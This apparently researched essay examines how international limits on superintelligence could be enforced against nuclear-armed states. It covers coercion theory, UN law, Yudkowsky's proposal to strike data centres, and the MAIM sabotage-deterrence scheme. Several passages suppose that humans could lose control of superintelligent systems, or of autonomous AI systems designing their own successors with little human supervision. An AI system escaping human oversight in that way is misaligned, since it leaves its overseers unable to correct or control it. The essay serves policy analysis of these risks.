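# Enforcing AI limits against nuclear-armed great powers

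## What makes a nuclear-armed violator hard to stop

International limits on AI development would be agreements among states not to build the most powerful AI systems, or to delay building them. No such agreement is in force. Most proposals aim at superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many would set a training threshold, a cap on the number of computing operations (FLOP) that anyone may use to train one model, and there is a full draft treaty of this kind. Supporters fear that people could lose control of a superintelligent system, so that a single violator would endanger everyone. Such an agreement needs enforcement, which here means anything other states do to stop or punish a violator, from public accusation to military attack. Enforcement is hardest against the nine nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United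 Kingdom, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Two of them, the United States and China, lead the world in AI.

Suppose the limits are in force and one of these two governments announces that it will exceed them. It says it no longer trusts its rival to comply, and it names the month when training will begin. This is an open breach, meaning prohibited development that the state does not conceal. Inspectors, chip registers and satellite images are of little further use here, because they serve to find hidden breaches.

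The American strategist Fred Iklé raised the same difficulty about nuclear arms control in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), arguing that the risk of detection will not deter a violator who expects to gain more from the breach than he loses by its consequences. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) quotes his later warning that a state may expect to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". A government that announces its breach has presumably already concluded that the gains outweigh the consequences.

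A violator's announcement helps the enforcers because their allies can no longer dispute the evidence. Allies of the United States have often doubted American evidence of violations, Roberts notes, and some probably found that more convenient than joining in penalties. But a violator that has announced its project no longer has to keep it small or scattered, and can use every chip it owns.

A government might also exceed a limit in small steps. Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966), describes a child told not to go in the water. The child dips his feet in, then stands in it, then wades, and no single step seems worth a quarrel. A state could pass the training threshold by a few per cent, call it a dispute over how to count operations, and go further the next time.

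Iklé's remedies fit AI badly. As Roberts recounts, Iklé distinguished measures that restore the military situation from before the agreement from measures that go further and punish the violator. Restoration deters little, because a state caught cheating ends up no worse off than if it had never signed. With AI, restoration would mean that the other states resume training too, which would end the cap. To go further under Iklé's scheme, the injured states must spend more on arms and accept sharper military competition. In AI, that would mean racing towards the systems that the agreement forbade. They could build more missiles instead, but that would not itself slow a training run. The remaining options are measures that hurt the violator or obstruct its AI work, such as sanctions, denial of chips, sabotage and force.

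### Deterrence and compellence

Deterrence is a threat meant to keep a state from starting something. A standard example is the Western garrison in West Berlin during the Cold War, which stayed in place and which Soviet forces would have had to fight if they attacked. Compellence, a term Schelling coined, is a threat or pressure meant to make a state stop or undo something it has begun. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American warnings had failed to keep Soviet missiles out of Cuba, so President Kennedy had to get them removed, and he sent out the fleet to show he was serious.

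Compellence differs from deterrence in who has to act. In Schelling's illustration, a driver who has parked across a road can sit and wait, while whoever wants him gone must drive at him fast enough to make the threat of a collision believable. Compellence also needs a deadline, because otherwise the other side can put off complying forever, and the deadline must leave time to comply. It also needs a believable assurance that the pressure will end if the other side gives way, because a state that expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to yield.

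An AI breach calls for deterrence before training begins and for compellence, or something close to it, afterward. In *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, Todd Sechser (2011) collected 210 threats, counting a threat as compellent only if it demanded a material change in the existing situation. He left out China's 1950 warning that American troops should not enter North Korea because they had not yet crossed the border, although Washington had already decided to send them. By this rule, a warning issued after a training run is announced but before it starts would still be deterrence. Schelling observes that a threat to stop something already under way, as a training run would be once it starts, has much of the same character as compellence.

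Scholars generally hold that compellence is the harder of the two, and Sechser collects four explanations:

- The side that makes the demand must also make the first move, so its threat is less believable.
- A state that gives in may invite further demands.
- Giving in under open pressure is humiliating, and the humiliation stirs national feeling.
- People resist losing what they have more strongly than they pursue gains of the same size.

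All four apply to a government that has told its public that the country's future depends on a training run. The first would matter less if the enforcing states believed their own survival was at stake, because they would then have a strong reason to carry out the threat.

Enforcers also have limited time to act. Breakout time is how long a state needs to complete a forbidden activity after openly abandoning the limits. Negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran wanted to extend the time Iran would need to produce enough enriched uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. A state that must still build its data centres may need years to break out of an AI limit. If it already has them, it needs roughly as long as the training takes, and any pressure that works more slowly comes too late.

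Slow pressure has the advantage of giving the other side no single moment at which to fight. In June 1945, French troops held the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against Allied wishes, and their commanders said they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. President Truman withheld supplies from the French army until it withdrew. According to Schelling, this worked because the French depended absolutely on those supplies. Denying chips to a violator follows the same logic, but it does not affect the chips the violator has already installed.

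It is also unclear what the violator would have to do to end the pressure. Schelling points out that when compliance means lasting good behaviour, the side applying pressure needs a pledge, a hostage or the means to apply the pressure again. A government can halt a training run in an afternoon and restart it the next week. If the run has finished, the government can hide copies of the model, and even a sincere promise to delete them would be hard to check.

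Having nuclear weapons may not make the enforcers' threats more effective. Sechser later extended his work in a book with Matthew Fuhrmann. The Arms Control Association's review of it, *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, reports that nuclear-armed states succeeded with 20 per cent of their compellent threats, compared with 32 per cent for other states. Against targets without nuclear weapons, nuclear-armed states succeeded 16 per cent of the time. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) find a success rate of 30 per cent for nuclear compellence and expect better odds for a state that can do far more nuclear damage than its opponent. These figures describe the side that makes the threat, so they do not show how often a nuclear-armed target gives way, which is the question an AI agreement raises.

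The book's explanation for the poor record leaves some doubt about whether that record would carry over to AI. According to *Standoffs*, one of its chapters, nuclear threats fail as coercion because the threatening state's survival is rarely at stake, and the consequences of carrying them out would be too severe for the threats to be credible. A government convinced that a rival's superintelligence could kill its whole population would think its survival was at stake, but it would still have to persuade the violator that it believed this.

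### Force against a state that can strike back

A preventive strike is an attack meant to destroy a capability before it becomes dangerous. The American and Israeli attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities are a recent example. Iran has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, yet Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, judges that efforts to destroy the facilities and to coerce Iran into negotiating its programme away have not succeeded so far.

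A nuclear-armed state relies for protection on its second-strike capability, the ability to answer an attack with nuclear weapons that survived it. This capability depends on more than the number of weapons. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) examined a commentator's claim that ten old bombers would be enough to deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. He calculated that even if the bombers stood far apart in very strong shelters, the chance that any one of them would survive was about one in a million. Surviving weapons must then receive an order, reach enemy territory, get through the defences and destroy their targets. Today's large powers meet these conditions by hiding missiles in submarines and spreading them over many silos. China has been loading missiles into new silo fields and developing an early-warning system, and Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World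 nuclear forces*, interpret its recent deployments as an effort to strengthen its second strike.

If an enforcer bombed only a data centre, the violator could retaliate with its intact nuclear arsenal. Attacking the arsenal as well would start the nuclear war that everyone wants to avoid. The violator also has what Schelling considered the easier position, because it only has to wait and threaten retaliation, while its opponents must make the first move.

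A limited strike would not necessarily lead to nuclear war, because states can sometimes keep a conflict from growing. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a yearbook summary from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, reports that in May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, yet both countries took steps to avoid escalation. The violator's threat also has a credibility problem, since nuclear retaliation for the loss of a data centre would invite a nuclear response from any enforcer that could still strike back. But India and Pakistan fought for only a few days, and neither was trying to take away something the other considered decisive for its future. Their conflict is therefore thin evidence about a campaign that would have to continue until the training stopped.

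### What the UN Charter allows

The UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another, with two main exceptions. The first is action by the Security Council under Chapter VII. If the Council finds a threat to the peace, it can order all members to impose sanctions (Article 41), and if sanctions are inadequate, it can authorise force (Article 42). In principle, these powers would cover a dangerous AI project. Roberts describes the Council as the final arbiter for the major arms control treaties when their own institutions fail.

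Enforcement action by the UN Security Council needs nine of its fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. All five (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) are nuclear-armed. A Council member that is party to a dispute must abstain from votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI of the UN Charter, but not from votes on enforcement under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto sanctions against itself. It can also block any amendment that would remove its veto, and in 1946 the Soviet Union refused to give up its own even on matters involving atomic weapons. The other four nuclear-armed states have no veto. The Council has imposed sanctions on one of them, North Korea, since 2006, but only because no permanent member vetoed those sanctions.

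A treaty could set its own trade penalties without a UN Security Council vote. Authorizing its members to bomb one another would be harder, because the UN Charter takes precedence over other agreements.

The remaining exception is Article 51, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack. Many lawyers would also allow force against an imminent attack, but a project that might become dangerous later fits that idea poorly. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and pleaded self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike, with the United States voting in favour. Enforcers could argue that superintelligence is a new kind of danger and that waiting for proof would be fatal. But they would be asking for a new rule, while the bombed state could invoke Article 51 as it stands and call on its allies to help.

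### The nuclear order in 2026

SIPRI estimates that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, about 9,745 of them in military stockpiles. Russia and the United States hold some 83 per cent of these, roughly 4,400 and 3,700 respectively. China has about 620 and is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country, and North Korea may have 60. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February, leaving those arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century (UN Secretary-General António Guterres, *Statement by the Secretary-General*, 2026). On 22 May the five-yearly review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, ended without an agreed document for the third time running. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) attributes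 much of the deadlock to a dispute over Iran, whose delegation wanted the attacks on its facilities condemned. Presidents Xi, Putin and Trump agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

### Coercion or consent

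The attempts since 1946 to restrain great powers allow a test of two opposed claims. The first is that a sufficiently determined coalition could stop even a nuclear-armed state. Its defenders can argue that sanctions, chip denial and sabotage all fall short of war, and that no government would choose its own destruction to protect a data centre. The best evidence for this claim would be a nuclear-armed state that gave up, under outside pressure, a programme it had begun and badly wanted. Roberts (2001) found few cases of any state returning to compliance without a change of regime.

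According to the opposing claim, limits on nuclear-armed states last only as long as each government continues to accept them. For example, Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, quotes Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov's promise that after New START, Russia would keep to the old ceilings "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. Nobody forces Russia to keep to them, and if the United States loaded more warheads onto its missiles, Russia would be free to do the same. The former American negotiator Rose Gottemoeller has warned that Russia could sprint ahead in such a race.

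The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because pressure can change what a government consents to. A state may keep a limit it dislikes because abandoning it would mean losing too much trade or prompting rivals to restart their programmes. The claims differ over a government that has weighed those consequences and abandons the limit anyway.

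## The 2023 call to strike data centres even in nuclear-armed states

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, argued in TIME magazine on 29 March 2023 that other states should bomb the data centre of a government that insists on breaking AI limits, even if that government has nuclear weapons. The same day, an open letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky had not signed it because he thought it asked for too little. He expected that a superhumanly smart AI, built under anything like the conditions at the time, would kill everyone on Earth.

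He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would shut down the large clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold and cap the computing power used in training, lowering the cap as training methods grew more efficient. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". They should also state openly that preventing extinction by AI took priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies would run some risk of one to stop large training runs.

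Some readers took this as a call for nuclear attack. VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that Yudkowsky wanted the world to threaten to "nuke" countries that carried on with the research. In a clarification dated 31 March, he wrote that he had meant a conventional strike on the data centre and still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. The risk he had in mind was nuclear retaliation by the state that had been hit, and he intended the rule to hold even against a nuclear power that threatened it. In his example, Britain, the United States and China come to believe that large training runs could annihilate their populations, and Russia starts building a large cluster. He argued that the three would not consider it in their interest to let Russia proceed, even if they were certain that it would retaliate with nuclear weapons.

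Yudkowsky restated the position in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), this time with North Korea as the violator. He wants force to be used as it is under a law, where states know the rule in advance and can avoid the force by obeying. He doubts that North Korea would answer a conventional strike with nuclear weapons, because doing so would end badly for North Korea, but he would accept the risk.

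### The strike as an inequality

Yudkowsky does not put his argument in mathematical form, but it amounts to a comparison of expected deaths. A strike is worth its risk if

a × s × A > e × N

where

- a is the chance that the project, if left alone, causes a catastrophe;
- s is the chance that the strike prevents it;
- A is the number of people the catastrophe would kill;
- e is the chance that the strike leads to nuclear war;
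- N is the number of people that war would kill.

Suppose, for illustration, that s is 0.5, e is 0.1, A is 8 billion and N is 5 billion. The strike then causes 0.5 billion expected deaths, whatever the value of a. It prevents 0.4 billion if a is 0.1, so it fails the test, and 2 billion if a is 0.5, so it passes. The deaths caused and prevented are equal when a is 0.125.

Estimates of a vary widely and fall on both sides of that figure. Yudkowsky's is close to certainty. If a is 1 and the other numbers are unchanged, a strike passes the test unless the chance of nuclear war exceeds 80 per cent. VICE called the danger a fantasy. Lawfare's review of the 2025 book that Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares considered the book's central thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, thought almost everyone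 would find the proposals deranged if the risk were about 1 per cent and compelling if it were 50 per cent or more, which fits the arithmetic. Governments have no agreed figure. Two governments that put a at 5 and 30 per cent could accept every other number here and still reach opposite conclusions.

The value of a also depends on which project it describes. Yudkowsky wants the legal limit set well below the point of danger, because nobody knows where that point is. The first project to exceed such a limit is therefore unlikely to be the fatal one, and the value of a for that project alone may be very small. Defenders of a strike can reply that a should include whatever follows if the limit collapses, since other states would be unlikely to respect a limit that one had broken unpunished. That is reasonable, but it makes a still harder to estimate, because it now depends on how several governments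 would behave over many years.

The other numbers are uncertain too. The table shows how large a must be for a strike to pass the test, using the values of A and N above.

| Chance of nuclear war (e) | s = 0.1 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 62.5% | 12.5% | 6.9% |
| 0.3 | never passes | 37.5% | 20.8% |

The figure of 5 billion for N comes from research on nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere, dim the sun for years and cause harvests to fail. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of possible causes, cites an estimate by Xia and colleagues that a war between Russia and the United States could kill over 5 billion people, and one between India and Pakistan over 2 billion. It also cites Reisner and colleagues, who expect less soot and milder effects. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*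 (Ross, 2025) reports that scientists remain divided. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies study requested by the US Congress, finds the largest uncertainties in how much would burn and how much smoke it would give off, and in how ecosystems and societies would respond. If N were 1 billion, a strike would pass the test at an a of only 2.5 per cent.

Counting only people now alive also favours caution about a strike. According to the extinction review, nuclear war is unlikely to directly end the human species, whereas Yudkowsky expects superintelligence to end it. Anyone who gives weight to future generations will therefore set A much higher relative to N, and may favour a strike even when a is low. This is probably the strongest reason for ranking extinction by AI above nuclear war, as Yudkowsky does, but it makes the decision depend on very small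 probabilities that nobody can measure.

### Whether a strike would stop the project

A data centre is easy to damage. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reported that the attack put two of the three zones in one of Amazon's cloud regions out of service. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that Amazon expected a "prolonged" recovery. But these were commercial sites in small states without nuclear weapons, and a large power has many more data centres.

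*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI?* (2026) models the effects of destroying much of either country's AI computing power. One round of strikes on the largest data centres has little effect, even if it destroys 90 per cent of the country's computing power, because new chips soon replace those lost. Attacks on chip factories have longer-lasting effects. The country can also give its surviving chips to its leading laboratory, which in some scenarios cancels most of the delay. The overall estimate is that strikes would cause a delay of one to five years and would require hitting several dozen targets.

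If that is right, s is small unless the enforcers use the delay well, for instance by persuading the violator to rejoin the agreement. They could also strike again, but each attack would bring a new risk of nuclear war. However, the model assumes that the country is building data centres at full speed and keeps racing after the attack. If limits had already held for some years, there might be far fewer chips to replace the lost ones, and a strike would gain more time. Strikes also do the most good early, before the chips are in place, when governments have the least evidence that a is high.

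### Whether the violator would believe the threat

Yudkowsky hopes that the threat will make the strike unnecessary. Suppose again that a is 0.1, and that there is an even chance the violator backs down when threatened. If it backs down, 0.8 billion expected deaths are avoided without a strike. Otherwise the enforcers strike, for a net loss of 0.1 billion expected lives. On average the threat saves 0.35 billion lives, so it seems worth making even though the strike itself fails the test.

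However, the violator can make the same calculation. It will see that once it has ignored the threat, the enforcers do better by backing down, so it has no reason to give way. The problem disappears if the enforcers put a at 0.5, because they would then rather strike than let the training continue. The violator has to believe that the enforcers believe in the danger, but its own view of superintelligence hardly matters.

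In his clarification of 31 March, Yudkowsky wrote that the allies in his example should spell out what they believe and what they will do, even if the Russian cluster were in fact harmless. The worst outcome is that Russia expects its threat of nuclear retaliation to make the allies back down, and they strike anyway. In 2026 he cited the view that Hitler invaded Poland partly because he had mistaken the polite language of British warnings for conciliation. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to his book with Soares, argues that even a leader who saw no danger in superintelligence would probably not want to test a coalition of great powers that feared for their lives.

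Enforcers cannot prove such fear with statements, because a government could make the same statements without being afraid. A government that still trains large models of its own will look as if it wants to keep a rival behind. Yudkowsky partly anticipates this in his essay, where he wants the United States to show China that it is not seeking an advantage. Shutting down its own clusters under inspection would be much better evidence, because the United States would be giving up a great deal. Even then, a violator might accept that the fear is sincere and still expect the enforcers to back down, because they would have to weigh a disputed danger against nuclear missiles that certainly exist.

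Critics have asked how the United States would respond if China told it to close its leading AI laboratory within six months or see its data centres bombed. Washington would probably suspect a bluff and fear that giving in would invite further demands. It might speed up the research and move the computers somewhere safer. VICE objected that an air strike by either country on the other would start a war. Unlike the imagined ultimatum, Yudkowsky's scheme would have a coalition announce one rule for everyone, including its own members, and a state could comply by a single known act. That eases the worry about further demands, but the state would still face the humiliation of giving way in public.

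### What the India–Pakistan conflict of May 2025 can show

No country has bombed a nuclear-armed state's AI data centre, so estimates of e have to come from other conflicts. The most recent is the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. Christopher Clary's *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025) reconstructs the fighting from incomplete and often false public claims.

After terrorists killed 26 tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir, India struck nine sites on 7 May. Two were in cities in Pakistan's Punjabi heartland, where India had not struck as deep since the 1971 war. India avoided military targets and called the strikes non-escalatory. Pakistan appears to have shot down several Indian aircraft that day, but its leaders evidently did not think this was enough. Pakistan sent waves of drones over the next two nights while publicly denying doing so, so the Pakistani public saw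 India's counter-attacks on air-defence sites as fresh aggression.

On 9 May American officials received alarming intelligence, the contents of which are not public, and Vice President JD Vance warned Prime Minister Narendra Modi that dramatic escalation was highly likely. That night India hit at least eleven sites, including the Nur Khan airbase near Rawalpindi, a little over a kilometre from the offices that plan Pakistan's use of nuclear weapons. Pakistan fired short-range ballistic missiles. The next morning its military announced a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees the nuclear arsenal, but about three hours later the defence minister denied that any meeting was scheduled. India and Pakistan reached a ceasefire that afternoon with American help, by which time fewer than 200 people had died.

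Pakistan had thus taken deep conventional strikes without using its nuclear weapons. But Clary knows of only two other cases of serious, deadly fighting directly between nuclear-armed states: the Soviet–Chinese clashes of 1969 and the Kargil war between India and Pakistan in 1999. None of the three became nuclear. If each had a 10 per cent chance of becoming nuclear, the probability that none would was 73 per cent. If each had a 1 per cent chance, it was 97 per cent. Someone who first thought the two values equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of about 57 per cent. The record hardly distinguishes between them, yet in the table above the choice between them changes the required value of *a* by a factor of ten. Ukraine's many attacks on Russian soil all belong to one war, so they add less evidence than the same number of attacks in separate wars would.

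The three cases are also a poor sample, because governments tend to start fights they expect to be able to control. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) draws on earlier work that attributes de-escalation between the two countries to each trusting the other not to force it into either a humiliating defeat or nuclear escalation. In May 2025 both governments could stop and declare victory, which a government bombed into halting its training run could hardly do.

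The value of e also changes from one crisis to the next. The Stimson Center's *Five Key Concepts to Understand the India-Pakistan Crisis* recounts that India crossed the line of control in Kashmir in 2016, bombed undisputed Pakistani territory in 2019 and went much further in 2025. Both countries believe their crises will not turn nuclear, and each one they survive may encourage a bolder move in the next.

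*Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods* (2019), a paper on what people could eat after a catastrophe that blocked the sun, cites two models that give a rough background risk of full-scale nuclear war of about 1 per cent a year. At that rate, an e of 0.1 would add about as much risk as a decade normally carries. It is unknown whether 0.1 is close to the right value for a strike on an American or Chinese data centre.

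### False alarms, non-signatories and unwilling powers

Even when a country openly breaches the limits, the enforcers may be wrong about the danger and risk nuclear war over a harmless project. If the project is hidden, the intelligence about it may also be false. Some critics fear that forged evidence, perhaps produced by an AI system, could lead governments to threaten a nuclear power over a cluster that does not exist. Yudkowsky proposes gathering all the specialised chips into a limited number of internationally supervised data centres, which would make such claims easier to check.

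The state under attack can make mistakes too. During the last night of fighting in 2025, Pakistan's military spokesman said that India had fired six missiles, all of which landed in India. Nothing suggests this happened. Clary thinks the claim may have been a pretext for Pakistan's own missile attack, or a misreading of signs that an Indian attack was coming. A government that detects missiles heading for a data centre likewise cannot be sure what they carry or where they will land. The enforcers could tell it in advance, but that would also give its air defences time to prepare.

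Many objected that the plan would mean attacking states that had never signed anything. Yudkowsky concedes that most agreements bind only their signatories and that his alliance would be extraordinary. He cites Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor as a precedent. A commenter on another copy of the essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, replies that the bombing was itself unlawful and that no known treaty permits force against an outsider that has attacked nobody. The moral problem is clearest in the case of a poor country that never agreed to the ban and wants a large model for medical research. Yudkowsky answers that superintelligence would kill people on the other side of the planet, so no country can treat it as a domestic matter. His organisation has since written a draft treaty that authorises force, but states that stay out of the treaty will not have consented to it. The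 objection is weaker when the target is a state that signed and then left.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that he did not expect the major powers to agree to this. The online supplement is more hopeful, arguing that leaders who understood the danger would join a ban to save their own lives. The threat of bombing is useful when most great powers are convinced of the danger and one is not. If all were convinced, there would be almost nobody to bomb, and if few were, there would be no coalition to do the bombing. In both of Yudkowsky's examples of a violator, Russia and North Korea, the United States and China are on the same side. If the United States or China were the violator, the coalition would have to act without that country and face its nuclear arsenal.

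## The 2025 proposal to deter superintelligence projects by threatening sabotage

In March 2025 three Americans proposed a way to restrain superintelligence projects without a treaty. They were Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They named it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it. Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds, which should deter it from trying. Yudkowsky wanted a coalition to enforce one rule on everybody, whereas under MAIM each power acts for itself and would normally start with something much milder than an air strike.

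The TIME article *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* predicted that MAIM would become "the default regime" because no great power would stand by while a rival approached a monopoly. It also recommended that governments make the regime more stable than it would be if left unmanaged.

### Why and how a rival would intervene

Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja restated the reasoning in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and each generation designs the next. A lead of a few months could then widen until whoever held it was developing new weapons faster than anyone could respond, perhaps including some that neutralise other countries' nuclear forces. People might also lose control of the systems, because they would be supervising very little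 of the work. Either outcome would endanger rivals, so they have reason to intervene whether or not they expect the project to go well for its owner.

Scholars disagree about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could thwart an attempt to do so. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the MAIM debate, expects that potentially dozens of warheads would remain usable.

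But a government may act on fear alone. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, note that a rival of the United States may doubt three things: that such dominance is possible, that the United States is on course to achieve it, and that the United States would use it to destroy the rival state. If the rival gives each a 50 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, it puts the chance of all three at 12.5 per cent. It would then attack only if an eighth of the loss it feared was greater than the loss it expected from the conflict.

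The government must also be able to see the project and disrupt it. Hendrycks and Khoja think states can now do both. Advanced AI development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that their owners cannot easily put them underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. Disruption can range from covert interference with training to physical damage.

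States would say in advance which projects they could not tolerate, and would begin with the mildest measures. Each further step would show that harsher ones could follow, while leaving time to negotiate.

The proposal includes several measures to keep sabotage from turning into war. States would build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people, and would avoid hardening them in ways that look like preparing a bid for dominance. They would keep discussing what alarms them, and share enough information for others to distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that runs consumer services. Inspections and checks on the location of chips could come later.

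### Prevention instead of retaliation

MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence in name more than in mechanism.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What sets off the response | A nuclear attack | A project that seems close to giving a rival dominance |
| What the response does | Punishes the attacker afterwards | Disables the project before it succeeds |
| What stability depends on | Weapons that would survive an attack | Projects that would not survive one |
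| When a response comes too late | Only if no weapons survive | Once the project has succeeded |

Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, considers the difference fatal. He argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that peace in the Cold War rested on neither side being able to strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM makes striking first the normal practice. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics should not judge a preventive scheme by the standards of a retaliatory one. They argue that MAIM does not require weapons that can survive an attack, or that the victim know who was responsible, because the likelihood of sabotage deters by itself. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That action has had poor results so far, even though Iran has no nuclear weapons.

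Anonymous sabotage also conflicts with the idea of an escalation ladder. Hendrycks and Khoja want early, limited attacks to serve as warnings that a rival has crossed a line. This requires the rival to know who attacked and why. Otherwise, it may blame an accident or another country.

The need to act beforehand makes timing much harder. A state whose missiles would survive an attack can wait until it is sure what has happened, but a state that relies on prevention may not be sure until its rival has already won. Mazarr adds that a project which reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks it could then block the attack. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published in the same month as the proposal.

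Deterrence therefore depends heavily on the speed of AI progress. If a recursion takes days, rivals may notice too late. If progress is very gradual, the leader may never get far enough ahead to frighten them into acting. Delaney thinks an intermediate pace, over months to years, would probably give China time to respond to an American project, and Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections fall in that range. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no single moment would justify an attack. If he is right, a rival has less to fear but also less clear grounds for sabotage.

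Rehman and his co-authors raised a further problem. A state that halts its project under threat loses the project, and so does a state that carries on and suffers sabotage. It may as well carry on. Iklé's objection to merely restoring the earlier situation was much the same. Suppose a project costs C, is worth W if it succeeds, and has a chance q of surviving sabotage. If sabotage costs its owner nothing beyond the project itself, trying pays whenever

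q × W > C

A prize worth a hundred times the cost justifies the attempt at any chance above 1 per cent.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state like this. If rivals threaten the most severe responses to the most dangerous methods, the state has a reason to choose safer ones. Protecting the project also takes money away from research. And if the state continues after repeated warnings, it has shown its intentions, so others can justify stronger measures. Those measures would change the state's calculation because it would lose more than its project, but they would also make a wider conflict more likely.

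### What rivals can observe

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, made the fullest case that rivals will misjudge each other's progress. His essay, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), appeared in AI Frontiers, an online magazine that Hendrycks edits. Arnold argues that counting chips and data centres is a poor guide to progress, since better algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which had needed much less money and infrastructure than leading American models, and senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Arnold adds that progress may come too fast for intelligence services to follow and may be scattered over many sites, and that spying to monitor a rival looks much like spying to overtake it.

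False alarms and missed advances would both be dangerous. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and prepares to sabotage a superintelligence project, when China is only planning a national cloud computing service. In another, American agencies overlook a powerful new model design and China reaches superintelligence first. Each side also knows that the other may attack if it suspects a breakthrough, which gives both a reason to attack early.

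Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they attribute the problem to the race itself, arguing that rivals would be frightened and badly informed even without MAIM. They add that agreed red lines and greater transparency would help. This is a fair answer if two states are already preparing to sabotage each other, but a weaker one if they are not. Mazarr notes that most reports on Chinese official thinking find no fear of an approaching strategic defeat. If governments prepared attacks and announced the conditions for using them, a mistaken report could lead to sabotage much sooner than it would today.

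*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how nuclear inspectors measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted but outwardly identical SS-25. No comparable measurement can show that an AI system will turn out to be dangerous, so inspecting AI is harder.

Even in an open breach, rivals do not know how close the project is to success, so they cannot tell whether they have time for another warning.

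### Where the line would be

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), Wildeford and Delaney object that MAIM has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. A state could advance in small steps, like the child in Schelling's example.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose that rivals treat the intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs its successors without human help, as a red line and disrupt it. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has brought down the American power grid. Laws also rely on inexact words like "reasonable".

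In their cyber example, a state waits until someone attacks it, and a collapsed power grid is hard to overlook. But a state applying MAIM has to judge research inside somebody else's laboratory. The definition of recursion excludes research in which AI merely assists people, but the change from assistance to autonomy is gradual, and outsiders would find it hard to say when it had happened. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering, which is arguably an early stage of that change.

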